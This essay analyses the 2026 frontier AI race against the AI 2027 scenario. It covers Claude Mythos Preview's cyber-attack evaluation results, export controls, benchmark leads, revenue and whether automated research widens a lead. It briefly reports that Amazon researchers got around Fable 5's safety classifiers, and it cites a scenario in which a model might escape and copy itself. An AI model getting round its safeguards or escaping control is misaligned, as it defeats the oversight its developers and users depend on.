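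The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

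These simulations are easier than real attacks because nobody was defending the network and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

### How quickly OpenAI caught up

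Anthropic had estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well in the AI Security Institute's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Two other public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate network attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

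The differences between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were too small to rank them. One more success in ten attempts is very weak evidence that one model is better, and with the 73% from the institute's first report, Mythos Preview would also have been ahead on the expert tasks.

However, the AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic finished training it. In May, the institute tested a newer, stronger version, which The Decoder confirms was the one partners received. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts and had never completed the industrial one.

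The institute's shorter tasks were no longer enough to tell the two models apart. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a cybersecurity version of the ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, including some newer and harder ones. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. On April 7, Mythos Preview had reached a level that the trend predicted for early November. On April 23, GPT-5.5 had reached a level predicted for late July. That puts Mythos Preview about three and a half months ahead of GPT-5.5, just inside AI 2027's range, though the error ranges are wide enough that the true lead could be much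 smaller or larger.

The catch-up time depends on the version too. GPT-5.5 matched the early version 16 days after the announcement. On June 11, more than nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI still considered the partners' version much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. OpenAI did not release its next main model until July 9. Anthropic's forecast of at least six months was clearly too long for the early version, but it may have been less wrong for the partners' version.

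This lead was in exploiting known flaws, which most of the benchmarks measure. The size of Mythos Preview's lead in finding new flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. But Project Glasswing also funded a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the tools the project already used.

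### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described it as the first widespread release from this more powerful tier of models. Anthropic's documents describe Fable 5 as a newer model than Mythos Preview, not as Mythos Preview with safeguards added. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5 and a restricted model called Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of "a new large language model", with the same weights. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners.

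The two configurations differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspect an attempt to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 otherwise performed about as well as Mythos 5. It also told partners that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases.

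Nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public got roughly the same general ability for less than half the price. Fable 5 immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and led the ECI by 0.77 points. In cybersecurity and biology, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, so the public still had a weaker model than the partners did. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next model. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

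Anthropic said it delayed the release because it needed better safeguards, and its release of Fable 5 once it had them supports this. It may also have had other reasons. Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in an interview quoted in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Mythos Preview was also expensive to use, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone. Fable 5's lower price is consistent with both that explanation and the official one.

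### Who was ahead in late April?

Epoch AI has no ECI score for Mythos Preview, but we can estimate one from Fable 5's score of 162.48. If Mythos 5 was "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview would probably score the same as Fable 5 or slightly lower. The table converts three possible scores into months at the frontier's usual rate of progress.

| Assumed score for Mythos Preview | Against GPT-5.4 Pro, April 7 | Against GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 |
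|---|---|---|
| 162.48, equal to Fable 5 | 3.4 months ahead | 0.7 months ahead |
| 161.48, one point lower | 2.5 months ahead | 0.2 months behind |
| 160.48, two points lower | 1.7 months ahead | 1.1 months behind |

These figures are rough. Anthropic's phrase "somewhat stronger" describes how partners would experience the two models, and nobody can confidently convert it into points. Fable 5's score might also be too low if its classifiers routed any benchmark questions to Opus 4.8.

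Still, the estimate greatly changes how OpenAI and Anthropic compared in late April. Among released models, OpenAI was five months ahead. With Mythos Preview included, the two companies were about level in general ability, and Anthropic was ahead in cybersecurity. By the same estimate, Mythos Preview was four to five and a half months ahead of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model, a gap about as large as OpenAI's public lead.

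This comparison includes Anthropic's unreleased model but leaves out OpenAI's. The omission matters much more for April 7 than for April 23, when OpenAI had just released its new model, though it was presumably already working on the next one. Anthropic's lead in the table on April 7 is roughly two to three months, but only over GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had been selling for a month. OpenAI must have had something close to GPT-5.5 by then, since it released the finished model 16 days later, after the AI Security Institute had tested it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best internal model was probably much smaller, and may not have existed.

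To settle this, we would need to know when each company first had its model. Anthropic wrote on April 7 that many partners had been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks", so a working version existed by about mid-March. The site gentic.news dates internal testing to February, but the same article gives the wrong month for the release of Opus 4.6, so its date is weak evidence. If February is right, Anthropic had the model for about four months before the public got anything comparable. OpenAI has not published the date when it first had GPT-5.5.

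Before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI also had a large public lead over a company with a better model on the way. The Mythos case is easier to check because Anthropic announced the model, published its scores and let outsiders test it. If Anthropic had not disclosed Mythos, anyone comparing public models on April 23 would have had a strong case that OpenAI was five months ahead.

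It is also hard to say how far Mythos Preview's advantage extended to AI research, the area that matters most in AI 2027. The AI Security Institute calculated that software time horizons in METR's data had been doubling every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. The shorter doubling time means the model was probably above the trend in software too, but the evidence is modest and doesn't directly measure how much faster Anthropic's own researchers were working.

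### The White House and the Commerce Department

In late April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organizations. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials apparently made the request because they worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at the same time.

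The White House had no legal authority to block wider access, and no threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with parts of the government, which were already bad because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

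Some agencies wanted the model despite the dispute. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly testing Mythos, and its staff were impressed by how fast the model searched for flaws. The agency that protects civilian government networks reportedly had no access. Foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried that they were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited Mythos almost entirely to American organizations.

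In June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone late on June 12. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

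Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify several software flaws. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

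Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor. But it reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong, and the order lasted less than three weeks.

The shutdown also affects how we should count Anthropic's time in first place. Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI from June 9, but no customer could use it for 18 days of that period. The best model on sale during those days was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had lost first place on the ECI.

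### Comparison with Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 and shows it to the government in February. The table compares this with what happened in 2026.

| | Agent-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about it | An inner circle at OpenBrain, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies | Everyone, from April 7 |
| Who could use it | OpenBrain | Anthropic, more than 50 partners and some government agencies |
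| Main danger given | It might be able to escape and copy itself | Attackers might misuse it |
| Hacking ability | Slightly below the best humans | Above all but the most skilled humans |
| Official response | Extra security requirements in a defense contract | A request not to widen access |
| Time until the public got something similar | About six months | Nine weeks |

Mythos's hacking ability matches Agent-2's almost exactly, but it arrived about ten months earlier than in the scenario. Officials were interested in it for the same reason as in AI 2027, where the Defense Department sees Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Agent-2 also triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was about security and gave no comparable figure, so the rest of Agent-2's abilities may not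 have arrived early.

The largest difference between Agent-2 and Claude Mythos is secrecy. In the scenario, almost nobody outside OpenBrain can check what Agent-2 can do, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos to a British government institute and dozens of companies, including a direct competitor. Project Glasswing's purpose required this openness, because Anthropic could not warn the owners of vulnerable software without revealing that it had found the flaws.

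In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 within weeks. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* mentions a Mythos leak in April and argues that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough for such a model, but it does not describe a theft of the weights. Anthropic's relations with the government were worse than OpenBrain's. Like OpenBrain, Anthropic talked to officials about its unreleased model, but within ten weeks of the announcement the government had asked it to limit access to one model and forced it to withdraw another.

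Anthropic's decision also shows that a company can withhold its best model without a lead like OpenBrain's. Its public models were up to five months behind OpenAI's during those nine weeks, yet its sales to businesses grew quickly that spring. Max Harms had doubted that any developer could keep its best work private for long, and nine weeks is short enough to fit his view. Withholding the model for half a year, as OpenBrain does, would have been harder, because OpenAI had released another strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 9. Without Fable 5, Anthropic would have had nothing on sale to match it.

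OpenAI also limited what the White House could achieve. In the same weeks that the White House asked Anthropic to keep Mythos from spreading, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, with safeguards, to anyone who wanted it. Axios reported that OpenAI was also helping federal agencies, state governments and foreign allies sign up for versions with fewer restrictions. In the scenario, the government can control access to Agent-2's abilities by dealing with OpenBrain alone, whereas in April 2026 it would have needed an agreement with at least two companies.

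## The top developers in the second half of 2026

Claude Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eight days later. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes its three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol, as roughly good, better and best. From then until late November, the best public model on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

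The table shows each company's main releases and who led the ECI afterwards. The margins use the rate of 14 points a year.

| Date | Model | ECI | Leader after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | Anthropic, by 0.7 months |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | Anthropic, by 0.7 months |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Anthropic, by 1 to 2 months |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | OpenAI, by 1.7 months |
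| By November 11 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 174 | Anthropic, by up to 6.9 months |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | Tied |

The scores come from three versions of the index. The first two are from Epoch AI's data of September 1, and the next two are from Lee's comparison later that month, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had risen to 162. Parekh (2026) gives the last two in *AI*, a newsletter issue published on November 26, and attributes them to Epoch AI. Hong confirms that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the ECI. Parekh rounds both scores, so one model could be almost a month ahead of the other.

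### A standstill, then two ties

Neither of the July releases set a record. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but slightly less than GPT-5.5 Pro, and Opus 5 scored just below Fable 5. The best public score did not change for 12 weeks after June 9. By the end of August it was more than two months behind Epoch AI's trend line.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index were about as close. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 and Sol also tied for first, with 67 points each, on a separate index of coding agents.

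In September the two companies tied again. On September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later it put Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol, though neither company had released a new model in between. Astra and Fable 5.1 also tied on the coding agent index, with 62 each. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their organization's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied for first with 65%.

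The two models had different strengths. Astra scored 59% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1. On GDPval-AA, a test based on 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Opus 5 second, while Astra ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's most intelligent. It reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are too close to 100% to measure a lead.

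### Anthropic's largest lead

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the first 11 days of November. Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, its best rival was GPT-6 Astra, which gives a margin of

$$\frac{174 - 166}{14/12} = 6.9 \text{ months}$$

That is larger than OpenAI's five months in April, and near the middle of AI 2027's range. The Artificial Analysis index supports the idea of a large gap. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, gives Fable 5.2's score as 65, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra 57. (Astra had 53 in September, so the scale had probably changed again.)

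The true margin was probably smaller than 6.9 months. Astra's score of 166 and Fable 5.2's score of 174 come from different versions of the ECI. If Epoch AI had revised Astra's score upward by November, each extra point would shorten the lead by almost a month. The frontier was also moving much faster than usual that autumn. It rose from 166 to 174 in about ten weeks, so at that pace the margin was about ten weeks.

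Fable 5.2 also used far more computing power to answer. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 19 minutes and $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model Anthropic released earlier in the autumn.

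Above all, the lead was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, so Fable 5.2 led alone for between 6 and 16 days. No other lead in these two years was both so large and so short. As with GPT-5.2 a year earlier, OpenAI must have nearly finished its model before its rival's came out.

After November 17, which company led again depended on the test. The companies were level on the ECI, and Anthropic was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI was ahead on GDPx, a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks in fields where the firm expects AI to matter most, including chip design, law and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. If every task counts equally, the difference is about six tasks, too few to be confident in OpenAI's lead.

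GDPx is also an imperfect test of ability because both companies' safeguards block some of its questions on cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Although GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, and OpenAI's general lead in September was also weak in that area.

### Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Google was close to the front in February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 1.4 months behind the best public model. Google's best score on the ECI then did not rise for almost six months, and by June 9 the gap had grown to 6.7 months. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, both from its cheaper line of models. Both scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.61, which made them useful to customers as cheaper alternatives but did not keep Google near the frontier.

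Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157.12, narrowed the gap to 4.6 months on August 13. GPT-6 Astra then widened it to around seven months. In early September, Google ranked seventh among developers on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

Google did better among users than in these rankings. On October 8, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) noted that Google led on Arena (formerly LMArena), which ranks models by user votes.

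By November 18 Google had released two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and then Neon. Carbon scored 10.9% on GDPx and Neon 10.1%, and Kan and colleagues concluded that Google was still "decisively behind" in almost every field they tested. Neon came first in biology, probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the questions. Some users declared Neon the best model in the world, and SemiAnalysis, which had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year, admitted it had been wrong. Kan and colleagues thought that most of the people praising Neon online were not working on problems hard enough to show that it was behind.

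Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rough measure of how long Google had trailed Anthropic. It scored 12% on GDPx when SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark on November 1, but Benaich was already discussing the model on October 8. By November 26, Google had therefore gone at least seven weeks without matching a model that was not Anthropic's best. Gemini 4 brought Google back into contention for third place, but it did not repeat what Gemini 3 Pro had done a year earlier.

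### Had the field narrowed to two companies?

Three commentators described the race differently within two months. Benaich called it a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Parekh called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, published by *Fortune* on December 4, also called it a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and Google.

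Pejic bases his argument on money rather than current models. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion in the largest stock market debut ever, and Google can fund AI from its other businesses. OpenAI was losing far more than Anthropic, and he thinks investors would now value it below its last private price. He assumes that money buys better models roughly in proportion. Google's record in 2026 weakens that assumption, because it had plenty of money all year and still fell from second or third place to seventh on one index. Pejic may be right about who can afford to continue, but OpenAI's models were well ahead of Google's when he wrote.

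Parekh's version best matches the summer's ECI scores. The table shows each leading developer's best public model at the end of August.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5.2 |
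| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.18 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 6.3 |

AI 2027 correctly predicted that the front of the field would pull away from the rest, but in the second half of 2026 two companies held the place it gave to OpenBrain alone. Every developer below them was between three and nine months behind. The field otherwise matched the scenario almost exactly.

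Moonshot, a Chinese company, came closest to the top two, but it was only 0.2 points ahead of the next company, much less than the error in either score. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, and Moonshot has usually released its models with open weights. Moonshot looked even closer to the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in July, when Kimi K3 scored 57 and the leader scored 61.

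Meta's position depended more on the index. It was last of these eight on the ECI, but in early September Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 12 Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a more powerful version called Muse Wonder Full. In a November article on Meta's cheaper Muse Ember, Artificial Analysis scored the ordinary Muse Wonder at 44. That was 21 points below Fable 5.2 and 13 below GPT-6 Astra, which had come out more than five weeks before Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full may have been better, but it would have had to score far higher to bring Meta close to Anthropic and OpenAI.

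FutureSearch was roughly right to pick Anthropic for first place at the end of 2026, even though it had ranked the company last of five for computing power and data. It was too optimistic about Google, which it thought might tie with OpenAI for second.

### The November proofs

All of these rankings compare public models. In late November, both leading companies released mathematical results that suggest how close their best systems were to each other, including any that customers could not use.

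On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

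VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are almost identical. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

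On November 24 OpenAI released two results, which the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explained in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One is a method for linear programming (finding the best choice under a set of simple constraints) that takes a manageable number of steps however many digits the numbers have. The other disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges always connects any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions.

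The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are the most informative, because both companies solved the same problem and published on the same day. If one of them had been six months ahead internally, it should have been able to find the proof long before the other. It might not have tried, or it might have kept the proof to itself, but a small gap is the simpler explanation.

But either company could have had its proof for weeks before publishing it, and OpenAI may have released its own because Anthropic had just done so. In that case, the timing is evidence of how the companies handle publicity more than of their research. OpenAI might also have heard beforehand that Anthropic had succeeded, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a good reason to spend more on it. That would be an example of the slipstream effects that Max Harms described in 2025.

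A proof is also a pass-or-fail test, so two systems that both pass may still differ greatly in ability. The companies' other results don't show which system is more capable, since Anthropic's success with the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's in optimization may only reflect which problems each chose to attempt. People contributed too. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

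The proofs also may not have required unreleased models. In a summary of OpenAI's progress, Parekh links groundbreaking mathematics to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days before its proof of VP ≠ VNP. A company can also give its own public model far more computing power than a customer would normally pay for.

OpenAI provided more direct evidence that it had a better model it had not released. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The measurements are for base models, before the training that turns them into products. Parekh read the chart as showing, on a logarithmic scale, about 0.87 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and 0.73 for the unreleased model.

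OpenAI's public models had therefore improved by 0.11 in 9.4 months. At that pace, the unreleased model was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by

$$\frac{0.03}{0.11 / 9.4} \approx 2.6 \text{ months}$$

Small errors in reading the chart would change the 2.6-month estimate by almost a month either way. The estimate measures how far OpenAI was ahead of its own products, and cannot be compared with Anthropic because each company measures perplexity on different text. Perplexity also leaves out the gains from teaching a model to reason. Still, the gap is large enough to matter. It would have given OpenAI a lead of a few months that no public ranking would show, unless Anthropic had a similar model in reserve, in which case the two companies were close internally as well.

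Anthropic probably did have one. Parekh writes that people at both companies were worried about what their unreleased models could do. This and the proofs make a large internal lead for either company unlikely in late November, but a lead of two or three months would fit the evidence as well as a tie.

### OpenBrain's revenue, earned twice

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and reaches an annualized rate of $55 billion. Both real companies were on course to match or exceed those figures.

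| | OpenBrain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Annualized rate | $55 billion | $81 billion | Heading for about $70 billion |
| All of 2026 | $35 billion | About $33 billion by the end of September | About $36 billion, at steady growth |

Anthropic's $17 billion comes from a securities filing of November 2. *Fortune* reported that this was 47% more than in the second quarter, which was 144% higher than the first. Those rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, or about $33 billion over nine months. In October, Anthropic must have passed OpenBrain's total for the whole year.

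OpenAI's figures are less certain. Pejic writes that its revenue was also growing by roughly 50% a quarter. If that rate held throughout 2026, OpenAI's revenue would be about $15 billion in the fourth quarter and $36 billion for the year. Its December revenue would annualize to about $68 billion. Parekh's $70 billion is therefore plausible for the end of the year but too high for the third quarter.

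The combined annualized rate, about $150 billion, is nearly three times OpenBrain's. Demand supported two companies of OpenBrain's scale at once, and their models were close substitutes. Parekh notes that their top models even had the same list prices.

OpenAI was paying much more for its share. Pejic calculates that its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts differ. Anthropic's loss was $567 million, so OpenAI's would have been over $13 billion. Anthropic was also stronger among businesses. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors, that Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on direct access to language models, almost twice OpenAI's share. Google is harder to rank because it sells much of its AI as part of other products.

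Chinese developers were much further behind in revenue than in model quality. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. On the ECI, the best of the six was within about four and a half months of the lead at the end of August.

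## Whether automated AI research would widen a small lead

By late November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI. A defender of AI 2027 could reply that the scenario's later events don't require a large lead at this stage. A lead of a month or two, which matters little while people do most of the research, could matter a great deal once AI does most of it.

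### The compounding argument

The reasoning in *AI 2027* goes roughly like this:

1. The company with the best model can automate more of its research than its rivals can.
2. Its algorithms therefore improve faster, so it gets the next model sooner.
3. The new model automates still more research, while the rivals have to work with weaker ones.
4. The leader's advantage in speed grows with each model, and its lead grows too.

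In the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 50 in September 2027.

Most of this is plausible, but the conclusion is ambiguous because a lead of the same number of months can come to represent much more progress.

Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, one month apart. Whatever the leader's model can do today, the follower's model will do in a month. If AI gives no help, the leader is ahead by one month of ordinary algorithmic progress, meaning what human researchers would achieve in that time. When the leader's multiplier is 10, the same month holds ten months of ordinary progress. At a multiplier of 50, it holds

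$$50 \times 1 \text{ month} = 50 \text{ months} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

The follower is still only one month behind. Its multiplier is lower than the leader's on any given day, but it equals the leader's multiplier of a month before, so the follower gets through each stage just as quickly as the leader did. (Computing power still grows at its normal speed in AI 2027 and accounts for half of ordinary progress, so the gap in overall progress would be about two years.)

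A four-year gap could also disappear quickly. *AI 2027* notes that very fast research would soon run into diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would take five years to reach those limits, a company with a multiplier of 50 would reach them in 36 days. The follower would catch up a month later, unless the leader had found a new approach or used its one-month lead to hold the follower back.

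### What would make the calendar gap grow

A lead measured in months grows only if the follower takes longer over each stage than the leader did. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, when DeepCent, two months behind, has 10. The two-month delay would be enough to explain the August difference, even if DeepCent were not falling further behind.

*AI 2027* gives DeepCent another disadvantage, which is a shortage of chips. It has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that shows how much this could matter. It treats researchers' labor and the computing power for experiments as equally important, so that

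$$\text{pace of algorithmic research} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power}}$$

With half the computing power and the same labor, a company would work at about 71% of the pace. If AI models do the labor, however, they need chips too. Half the chips would then mean half of both inputs, and half the pace. In that case DeepCent would need four months to repeat what OpenBrain did between June and August, and by December it would be four months behind. (AI 2027 still has it two months behind in October.)

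Extra chips become more valuable as labor becomes plentiful. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce in March 2027 equals 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster, but this only quadruples its algorithmic progress. By September, its main shortage is computing power for experiments. If two companies had similar AI researchers, the one with more chips would probably pull ahead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about the same amount of computing power and Anthropic had around a third less, so none of them had the twofold advantage over its rivals that OpenBrain has over DeepCent.

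*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), on the writer Benjamin Todd's blog, describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If that difference had lasted, it could have turned a small lead in models into a large lead in computing power. But by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, which is less than fivefold a year and about the same as OpenAI's.

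A secret method could also lengthen a lead by making the leader faster than a rival at the same stage with the same chips. Keeping a model private protects an existing lead more than it extends one, because it stops rivals from using the model in their own research before they can build an equivalent, but doesn't make the company that built it any faster.

### How rivals kept up

In 2025 and 2026, several things helped trailing companies get through each stage faster than the leader had. Max Harms called these slipstream effects and expected them to continue even after the benefits of access to the best models started to compound. The evidence for these effects varies in quality.

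Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. But Meta was still more than six months behind on the ECI a year later, so hiring the right people evidently isn't enough to catch up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and live with people from other AI companies, and many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

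Published methods spread without anyone changing jobs, which saves rivals time, but rivals still have to make the methods work. In a 2026 test of automated research, for example, Epoch AI asked models to match a training technique from a January paper they had not seen. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and both models seemed to know the technique from their training data. However, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither model matched the paper's result. Astra built on a partial copy of the technique, and Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but gave up.

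Companies also protect unpublished methods as if rivals could use them. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of this information was apparently so easy to use that even describing the redactions risked revealing it.

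Training on a rival's outputs is a cheaper way to catch up, because the leader's model supplies worked answers to learn from. Anthropic built safeguards against this into Claude Fable 5. Copying probably helps companies further behind more than it helps Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company can't copy a rival's model until it has access to that model.

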